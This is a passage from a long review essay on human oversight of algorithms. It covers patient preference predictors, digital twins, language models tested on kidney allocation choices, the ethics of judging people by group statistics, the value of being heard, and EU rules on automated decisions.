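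Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. They tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and instructions or explanations have not reliably fixed this. The policies may therefore make things worse. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official reviews every case, and can blame the official when something goes wrong.

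The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study corrected hardly any of the algorithm's racial bias, which supports Green's argument. So does the finding that most judges' overrides did harm. The 10% of judges who did better show that oversight can work, but a rule that gives every judge the same discretion also allows the errors of the other 90%. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone, and suggest learning from the best judges and limiting the discretion of the worst. A later section covers methods that use human judgement only where it helps.

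Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both. A critic could reply that this sets a higher standard for algorithms than for the unaided officials they replace, whom hardly anyone tests. Meeting it would also take time and data that a small agency may not have. But an agency that already keeps records of overrides and outcomes could do at least part of the check, as the bail study did.

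Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a person involved. Alur and colleagues warn that their test captures only one notion of expertise, and that an expert's failure on it would not by itself justify automation. A defendant may want someone who can be held responsible for the decision, even if that person predicts no better than a formula.

### Outcomes and values

All this research scores people against a recorded outcome, such as a missed court date, a grade above 3.5 or a return to hospital. It can therefore show whether private information improved predictions of that outcome, but not whether a decision respected what the person cared about.

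Suppose two patients with the same bleeding score arrive on the same evening. One has a husband dying at home. She understands the risk and asks to leave, so the doctor lets her go and admits the other patient. She is with her husband when he dies, and two days later she comes back with more bleeding. The other patient turns out to have needed no treatment. ExpertTest would count this pair against the doctor, just as if he had misread her condition. The pair would have counted in his favour if she had stayed in hospital against her wishes and the other patient had gone home.

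The student who had trouble walking is a similar case. Classes in nearby buildings might have spared that student daily pain without changing any grades, in which case the results would not reflect the adviser's effort. Survival can't be the measure either when doctors have to recommend surgery or comfort care for premature babies, because some parents choose comfort care knowing that their child will die. A researcher would have to ask those parents whether the doctors had understood them.

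## Can a model predict what a person would have said?

Unlike the parents of a premature baby, a patient in a coma can't tell a researcher whether the doctors understood them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when doctors need a key decision from adults in hospital, between a quarter and a third of those patients lack the capacity to make it. Many have left no written instructions, and those that exist are often too vague for the case at hand.

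Someone else, usually a relative, then has to decide. Bioethicists call this person a surrogate. Under the usual standard, she should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if she thinks another treatment would be better. Her task is therefore partly prediction, which a computer might be able to help with.

### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates' guesses with patients who can still answer, because an unconscious patient can't say what she wants. They describe a hypothetical illness to the patient, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to guess her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 studies that did this with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong the patient's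 life.

The surrogates guessed right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites this figure and notes that surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law had assigned, and that earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve the guesses. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations may make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know without making their guesses more accurate.

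*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* offers more hopeful evidence. In the studies it covers, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study, earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy. In another, relatives guessed better if they had listened to the patient discussing her values with a researcher. These two studies had only 50 and 60 patient-surrogate pairs.

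Surrogates may also focus more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates did.

Percentages like 68% are hard to interpret without knowing how often people give the most common answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on imaginary strokes, asking, for example, whether the patient would want a procedure to remove the blood clot instead of a drug to dissolve it.

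| | Patient wanted the procedure | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate guessed yes | 2 | 9 |
| Surrogate guessed no | 17 | 172 |

The surrogates correctly predicted the answers of 174 of the 200 patients (87%), but guessing no for every patient would have been right for 181 (90.5%). The surrogates identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

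κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side said yes. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. For the clot procedure, pₒ is 0.87 and pₑ is 0.86, so kappa is only about 0.07. Across the study's four scenarios it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall.

### Predicting from similar people

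In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler explain, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and general attitudes, and about the treatments they would want if they had various illnesses. A statistical model would learn how treatment preferences vary with these characteristics. If 700 of 1,000 respondents who resembled a patient wanted a ventilator after a severe stroke, the model would give a 70% chance that she would want one too.

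This method relies on surveys of people other than the patient. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. It could inform a discussion between the doctors and the surrogate, or the doctors could follow it unless the surrogate objected. In the strongest version, the doctors would follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first such predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people, who had said whether they would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models: one that used only demographic facts, one that used information a hospital's electronic records would probably contain,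 and one that added richer information about the person's preferences.

All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did. The best result was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. The comparison with partners is the strongest part of the study because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question.

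However, a model that ignored every personal detail would have been nearly as accurate. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) used the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, predicting yes for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, only about five percentage points below the best model. The richer personal information can't have added more than that unless the demographic model did worse than predicting yes for everyone.

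Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital. Those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. Some of the answers that Starke and colleagues' models learned to predict may therefore rest on a factual mistake, which even a perfect predictor would repeat. A doctor who asked the patient in advance could explain the odds and then ask again. The survey answer is a proxy label for what the person would want if she understood the treatment.

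### A model of one patient

Critics of Rid and Wendler objected that a choice based on what similar people want doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, even if it is accurate. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions, emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the paper.

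They propose fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and trains it further on the patient's own words, so that it becomes more likely to produce text like hers. Doctors or relatives could then ask it about a treatment. If the patient had planned ahead, she could also have answered a choice experiment for the model to learn from, and said which of her data it should use.

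Using a model to predict what a person would have said is still mostly a proposal. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that nobody had successfully introduced a predictor of either kind into clinical practice. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. They call Starke and colleagues' results a promising early sign. But those models learned from survey answers, so the results don't show that a model can infer a wish about resuscitation from years of emails.

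A project at the National University of Singapore collects preferences directly from people while they can still express them. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a language model that presents a person with medical scenarios, learns how she weighs considerations such as longevity and independence, and suggests choices in new scenarios, showing her which values led to each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine doesn't say how many people took part, or whether they gave their own answers before seeing the system's. The order matters because someone may accept a reasonable suggestion that she wouldn't have made herself.

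### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor faces a dilemma. It is supposed to be accurate and to base its answers on evidence about the individual patient rather than on general correlations. If the patient's emails and records contain evidence of what she would want, the family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer, but it can only base that answer on patterns in what other people have written.

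Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. She might survive on life support but would be completely paralysed. In one version of the case, Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly conclude that she wouldn't want life support. But its answer wouldn't show, as the message does, that the remark was recent, serious and part of a long conversation with someone she trusted.

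In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model might still answer that she wants to stay on life support, and her family could not tell that this answer was based on less evidence than the first. The model might even imitate her style, which would make its guess sound like her.

The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. She had recently told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model that learns from the frequency of her statements would probably reproduce the old view, because she had expressed it far more often than her doubts.

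Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in the patient's messages and records, sort them by whether they support or oppose a treatment, and show each one word for word with its date and source. The family and doctors would then judge what the passages meant. She acknowledges that the tool could expose more private information than a predictor would, including messages from other people, and that it might leave a family undecided.

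Her argument is strong against a model that gives only an answer, but weaker against prediction in general. There is usually some evidence about what a patient would want, though it is rarely decisive. Suppose a patient never mentioned life support, but once left hospital early against advice, gave up a treatment that made her tired, and wrote that she dreaded depending on others. Suppose also that each of these facts is twice as common among people who would refuse life support as among people who would accept it. If the odds of refusal were even to begin with, and the three facts are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, a probability of 89%. A relative reading the facts one at a time might conclude that the record contained no answer, because no single fact settles the question.

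Marchegiani could reply that the "twice as common" figure comes from other people, so the prediction still relies partly on a population correlation. That is true, but a sister reading the same messages relies on one too. To get from "I dread depending on others" to a decision about a ventilator, she needs some idea of what people who say such things usually want.

The search tool also has to interpret what it finds. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, it lists her organ donor registration among the signs that she may not have wanted life support, and an email about the importance of her faith among the signs that she may have wanted it. But many organ donors would want every chance to survive. Someone still has to infer the person's wishes from the records, though a reader can spot a doubtful classification because the tool shows its sources.

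Earp and colleagues don't answer this dilemma directly, but they argue that critics should compare a predictor with the alternative, often a distressed relative who guesses wrong a third of the time. Some patients have no relative. They also suggest that a model's prediction could come with reasons, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. This is difficult with a fine-tuned model because, as Marchegiani points out, nobody can yet reliably trace its answer to a particular message.

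A developer could combine the two proposals by searching for relevant passages, then giving them to a language model with their dates and asking for a prediction and its reasons. The family could check each reason against its source. This would address Marchegiani's complaint about lost context, and the system could indicate when it had found nothing relevant. Nobody has shown that families would decide better with the prediction than with the passages alone.

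### Digital twins

Researchers have much more evidence on predictions about people who can still answer, because they can compare each prediction with what the person says. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or group would. One that imitates a real person is often called a digital twin.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. They then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time and asked it to answer questions as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time.

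When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues emphasise a figure of 85%, which is the simulations' 69% divided by this 81%. It means that the simulations matched the participants' earlier answers 85% as often as the participants themselves did. Marchegiani, like Earp and colleagues, cites a figure of about 85% as if it were the share of answers the model got right, which makes the simulations look more accurate than they were.

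The study's most useful comparison is with simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, sex, race and political views, which reached 71% on the same relative scale. The interview added about 14 percentage points, which is good evidence that two hours of conversation contain information that a short list of facts leaves out. Some of the added accuracy probably came from opinions that participants had expressed in the interview, as Marchegiani would expect. It is less clear how far the method extends to subjects the interviewer never raised.

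Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested this more severely in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people on a typical question. The twins did better for people who were more educated, richer or politically moderate.

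The detailed personal data helped the twins predict who would score higher or lower than others, but it did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the group's average.

The results of the two studies differ less than they appear to. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, and a model gets many of those by giving the most common answer, as the stranger did with the stroke patients. The later study used a correlation, which measures only whether the model can tell people apart, so giving everyone the most common answer doesn't raise it. That study also covered a wide range of new experiments instead of a standard survey. Both studies used models that are now out of date. Newer ones may do better, but even a more capable model has to guess when the information about a person doesn't contain the answer.

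### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can match a group's average exactly and still be wrong about many of the people in it. Suppose 70 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 30 don't, and a model has no information that separates them. If it predicts yes for 70 patients chosen at random and no for the rest, its total will be right. But on average it will be right about only 58 patients: 49 who want resuscitation (70% of 70) and nine who don't (30% of 30).

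The model would be right about more individuals if it predicted yes for everyone, since 70 of them would say yes. But this would make the group look unanimous and get all 30 dissenters wrong. Without more information about each person, a developer has to choose between representing the group's disagreement and being right about as many individuals as possible.

The same conflict arises when people answer on a scale. If Y is a person's answer and X is what the model knows about her, then

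Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The best guess for each person, by average squared error, is E[Y | X], the average answer among people with the same information X. The first term on the right is the variance of these guesses, and the second is the irreducible error from the Fragile Families analysis. The guesses therefore vary less than real answers do, unless the information fully determines the answers. If the best guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, their standard deviation is a fifth of that of the real answers.

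Peng, Toubia and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers varied less than people's answers. This can be a sensible response to uncertainty when a doctor needs one answer about one patient, but it is misleading for a policy-maker who wants to know how much the public disagrees.

Language models can also misrepresent minorities in particular. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When they told a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers were less varied than those of real members. The answers could also be closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say than to what its members say.

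Wang and colleagues trace this to how developers train the models. Online text rarely comes with its author's identity, so a model may learn about blind people, for example, largely from what sighted people have written about them. Training also rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which favours a group's typical view over its rarer ones. A personalised predictor that found nothing relevant in a blind patient's emails would fall back on these outside accounts and typical views.

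### Language models on kidney cases

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) later tested language models on the kind of choice that Ruth and Daniel's hospital faces. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they gave several models the same pairs of imaginary patients that people had judged in earlier studies, including those by Freedman and colleagues and McElfresh and colleagues. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek.

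When one patient was better off in every respect, the models nearly always chose the same patient as people did. They also favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. But their choices about dependants differed from people's. For example, if two patients differed only in how many family members relied on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, while most people chose the one with more. A hospital that used it to simulate public opinion might conclude that the public thinks Ruth's children should count against her.

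The disagreements were larger when one consideration had to be traded off against another. People generally put age before drinking, but would sometimes choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker who was also in poor health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker. In cases that had divided people, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and expected working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may choose differently, but better reasoning alone wouldn't reveal how much the public thinks a child should count.

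The models' answers also failed to reflect how much people disagreed. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers ran each model 60 times, the share of answers that differed from the model's usual choice ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. Llama 3.3 was the most consistent, with two such answers out of 840. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a hospital would probably put its questions to a single model repeatedly, which is a reason to compare many people with repeated runs of one model.

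To see whether training would help, they fine-tuned four smaller language models on the choices of 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs, 30 of which were used for training and ten for testing. In one version, participants had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also flip a coin. The table compares the best of the four models with two conventional methods that learned only from these data.

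| Method | Correct when people had to choose | Correct when they could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Small neural network | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Before it was fine-tuned on people's answers to these questions, the language model was not much better than a coin toss at predicting their answers when they had to choose, despite all the text it had learned from. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the model then did only as well as a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that a computer can learn in moments. The patients differed in just three features, so knowledge of language may not have helped much.

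The fine-tuned model was trained on everyone's pooled answers, so it learned what people in general would choose. Dickerson and colleagues also gave a language model a few examples of one person's choices, and found that this failed to recover that person's preferences.

The original models hardly ever chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed. After fine-tuning, the models flipped coins much more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. If a hospital wanted to hold a lottery whenever people were torn and used these models to find those cases, it would mostly hold lotteries in the wrong ones.

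## Is anything lost when the prediction is right?

Critics argue that acting on a model's predictions could wrong a person even if the model always gave the answer she would have given. The prediction might match her choice without being based on her reasons, or using it might mean treating her only as a member of a group. She would also lose the chance to speak for herself.

### The person's own reasons

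In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Suppose a survey finds that 90% of women like S would refuse the tube, and suppose S would have refused it too. If the doctors remove it because of the survey, S gets what she would have chosen.

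The philosopher Stephen John has argued that respecting S's autonomy takes more than predicting her choice correctly. On a strict version of his view, people deciding for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. S might have refused because she hated depending on others or because of her religion, but she is unlikely to have refused because most women of her age do.

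If someone chose S's treatment by tossing a coin, nobody would say they had respected her, even if it landed on the treatment she wanted. But the coin would be right by luck, whereas the model in this example is always right. The objection therefore has to be about the kind of evidence the model uses, not the risk of error.

In their later reply to critics, Earp and colleagues describe a grandfather with a firm wish about treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can follow the wish without knowing his reasons. The example is most convincing if he told them what he wanted. Following an instruction respects the person who gave it, even if he never explained it, but S gave no instruction.

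Earp and colleagues add that some preferences may not come from reasoning at all. They also take relatives' frequent wrong guesses as a sign that relatives don't often know the patient's reasons either. The second point is weaker, because a daughter could understand her father's reasons and still misjudge how they apply to being put on a ventilator.

Knowing people's reasons helps when circumstances change. Suppose two men both say they would refuse a ventilator, one because he thinks he would never speak again and the other because his religion forbids it. A model predicts both answers correctly. If doctors then found that patients usually recover their speech, the first man would change his mind and the second would not. A model that had learned only their original answers would miss this difference. A better model would predict their new answers too, so the example is about accuracy on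 a wider range of questions. That leaves John's claim that reasons matter even when every answer is right.

A personalised predictor would learn from S's own words and decisions, but it could also use information about her that is unrelated to her reasons. The 2024 proposal would allow the model to use purchasing and browsing histories. If people who buy running shoes tended to refuse feeding tubes, S's running shoes would count as personal evidence, even though they had nothing to do with why she refused.

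A model can also correctly predict a choice that conflicts with the patient's deeper values. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept him from agreeing to intravenous drugs. A perfect model of his behaviour would predict another refusal. They agree with the bioethicist Ben Schwan that the predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, leaving out irrational fears and moments of weakness.

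This is sensible in the needle case, but it makes the predictor much harder to test, because agreement with what people say they would choose can't show that a model has found their deeper values. Somebody also has to decide whether a refusal expresses a value or a fear. A doctor can ask a patient who is awake whether he wants help overcoming the fear.

### Preferences about how to decide

Jakob Mainz, another philosopher, points out that patients may care how others decide for them, as well as which treatment they get. S might have wanted her husband to choose, even knowing he could get it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that their model could predict this preference too. But someone who didn't want a computer to infer her wishes would probably not want it to infer whether she minded, so it is much better to ask her about this in advance.

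Surveys suggest that most patients prefer the method most likely to get them the treatment they want, even over one that would be less stressful for their families. In interviews, most relatives who had made treatment decisions for a patient supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy, but they overwhelmingly thought that the choice to use it should be theirs. Some said they would ignore the predictor because they had done what they thought was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen.

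This is good evidence against assuming that patients would find a predictor disrespectful. But it compares accuracy with the family's stress, not with being understood, so it doesn't show that patients would be content with a correct answer that nobody could explain. A majority also can't waive the objection for a patient who disagrees.

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute by proposing a different use for predictors. When nobody can tell what a patient would have wanted, doctors often decide according to her best interests. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if it is wrong to use impersonal information to guess her choice. That would give developers a less controversial setting in which to test the technology, but it doesn't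 answer John's objection.

### Judging a person by a group

In 2018, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared patient preference predictors to an old puzzle about evidence in court. In one version, which L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers, who kept no record of who paid, sue one spectator, Sam, for the price of a ticket. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that Sam didn't pay is 501 in 1,000, or 50.1%.

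Most people think that Sam shouldn't lose on this evidence. If he did, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators, win every case, and collect again from the 499 who had paid. Many people would still feel uneasy if 900 of the 1,000 had sneaked in, so the thin margin isn't the only problem. Learning later that Sam had sneaked in wouldn't help much either. The verdict would be correct, but the court's only evidence against him would still have been that most of the spectators hadn't paid.

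Suppose instead of attendance figures, the organisers have a witness who says she saw Sam climb the fence, and witnesses like her are right 70% of the time. Courts accept such evidence, although it is less reliable than the figures would be with 900 gatecrashers. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation based on what they call sensitivity. If Sam had paid, the witness probably wouldn't have said this, but the attendance figures would have been the same. They also argue that if courts relied on attendance figures, buying a ticket wouldn't protect Sam, so he would have less reason to buy one.

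The survey of women like S fails the same test, because it would have given the same result if S had wanted to keep the tube. A message in which she discussed life support would pass, because she would probably have written something different if her wishes had been different. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who finds this kind of evidence troubling in court should find it troubling at the bedside too.

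The best reply is that all judgement relies on generalisation, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A court believes the witness because other people with a clear view have usually reported accurately what they saw. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it worked in a trial of 5,000 strangers is also judging one person by a group, and her patients have no good reason to object.

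Schauer's reply shows that nobody can avoid generalising, but not that every generalisation is equally acceptable. That depends partly on what happens if the decision-maker ignores the statistics. A court can dismiss the claim against Sam and leave him as he was. S's doctors have no neutral option, because they must either continue feeding her or stop, and without the survey they may have to guess. Ruling against Sam also means accusing him of something, while making a prediction about S does not. The case against using group statistics is therefore much weaker for S than for Sam.

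### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Loans and promotions fall between these two cases. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had denied someone something, such as a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. The title comes from a participant who complained that a system had ignored a man's ability and considered only his statistical chance of success.

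Others were happy with the use of statistics, and one accepted that young men should pay more for insurance because they have more accidents. Participants tended to object less when the prediction rested on something the person had done, such as failing to repay a debt, or when the person could have acted differently. One said people don't choose their gender or where they are born.

The researchers also varied how the company explained its decision. One kind of explanation described a similar customer. For example, an insurer told Sarah that Claire, a similar driver, had had an accident in the following year. Another kind said what would have changed the result, such as an extra £2,000 of income. When 65 people online compared four kinds of explanation, they rated the first kind as less fair than the second. But when 325 people each saw only one kind, or no explanation, the kind they saw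 made little difference to most ratings.

People seem to dislike being judged by someone else's accident, at least once they have seen an alternative. But a company could give either explanation for the same decision by the same model. If rewording the explanation makes the process seem fairer, people's ratings don't reliably show whether the company treated them as individuals.

The participants were also judging decisions about invented people and had nothing at stake themselves. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which clear, individualised reasons made decisions seem fairer, whether the decision-maker was a person or a machine.

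### Being heard

One of the 19 participants complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation". Binns and colleagues considered asking people whether they could express their views during the process, a standard question in fairness research. They dropped it because people found it hard to interpret when the decision-maker was a computer. The study suggests that people miss having a voice but does not measure how much.

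Psychologists have tested whether being heard matters to people when it can't change the result. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a performance goal. Some could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than students who couldn't comment did, but less fair than students who commented beforehand did. People seem to value both the chance to influence a decision and the respect that listening conveys.

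A sceptic would say that people can feel fairly treated when they aren't. An employer could use these results to pacify rejected applicants with a feedback form that never affects a decision. Defenders of a right to be heard need a reason that doesn't depend on how people feel, and legal philosophers have offered one. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes Lon Fuller, who thought that courts are distinctive because the person affected takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. For Jeremy Waldron, a hearing respects people because it treats them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On this account, a judge who could predict everything Sam was going to say would still owe him a hearing.

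It is less clear that the listener has to be human. Chen and colleagues gave Americans descriptions of legal cases in which the judge was either a person or an AI, and either held a hearing or didn't. People thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both. An AI judge who offered a hearing could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected more accuracy and thoroughness, not because they thought only a human could understand them. Participants were again rating other people's cases.

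### Hiring systems that make mistakes

A newer experiment put people in the position of the person the system judges. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in six ways, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each improvement raised a system's chance of being chosen.

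| Improvement | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
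| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If so, an appeal that always succeeded for wrongly rejected applicants should be worth three times as much when the error rate is 30% as when it is 10%, because it would rescue 30 of every 100 qualified applicants instead of 10. The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed, and the researchers' test ruled out a change of more than three points in either direction. The values of an audit and of asking for a human from the start were also stable. For human involvement, the researchers could not rule out a change of more than five points, but they found no evidence that people valued it more as errors increased.

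This fits the idea that people want an appeal partly for its own sake. But people may also have failed to combine the two facts. They noticed the error rate, since it affected their choices about as much as adding a human did, but they may have treated an appeal as good to have regardless of that rate, much as donors offered about the same to help one child or 20. Nobody told them how often appeals succeeded, either. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the experiment can't show whether people would want an appeal against a system that was always right.

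### What asking costs

Asking people can burden them even when it improves the decision. Writing instructions for future medical care takes time and requires thinking about paralysis or death, and most people don't do it. Earp and colleagues note that decades of campaigns to encourage it have had little effect. They also cite a review that found no evidence that such planning made people's care more likely to match their goals.

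People also give up privacy when they answer. Daniel would have to tell the hospital about his finances to explain why he refused two kidneys. People who know that others will read their answers may change them, for instance by stressing family or religion more. But a model that reads S's emails could learn far more about her than an interviewer would, and she can't choose what to leave out. Earp and colleagues suggest getting permission in advance and running the model on local computers, which would keep the emails from outside companies but not from the hospital.

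Relatives may suffer most from being asked, because they can feel solely responsible for a death. A prediction might ease that burden, or add to it if a husband believes the computer is wrong and has to defend his view to the doctors. An anonymous reviewer of Earp and colleagues' paper warned that even an optional predictor could make families feel obliged to use it. These burdens are a reason to offer people a say without requiring them to take it.

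### What European law grants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a limited right to be heard. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require it to include these three.

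Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank can't avoid it just by having an employee sign every decision, because the reviewer must have the authority to change the result. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature at the lender therefore doesn't remove the woman's protection. But if the lender gives real weight to other things, Article 22 may not apply, and she would then lose the right it gives her to put her point of view.

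The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these automated decisions. In February 2025, the same court ruled on a phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Participants in Binns and colleagues' study preferred this kind of explanation to hearing about a similar customer.

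The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, avoiding relying on them too much, and overriding them. This requires more than signing off on the system's output, although the evidence that human reviewers improve decisions is mixed. But it gives powers to the overseer rather than the applicant, so an overseer could comply fully without ever speaking to the applicant.

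Under Article 86, a person has a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give her a right to reply.

Many of these rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 14 is among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, whose original start date was August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the definition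 of a high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use it before the other rules apply.

None of these four provisions requires an organisation to ask a person what matters to her before it decides. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does give people the right to be heard before a measure that would harm them is taken, but it binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies, not a bank or an employer.

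## How can elicited values and recorded data be combined?

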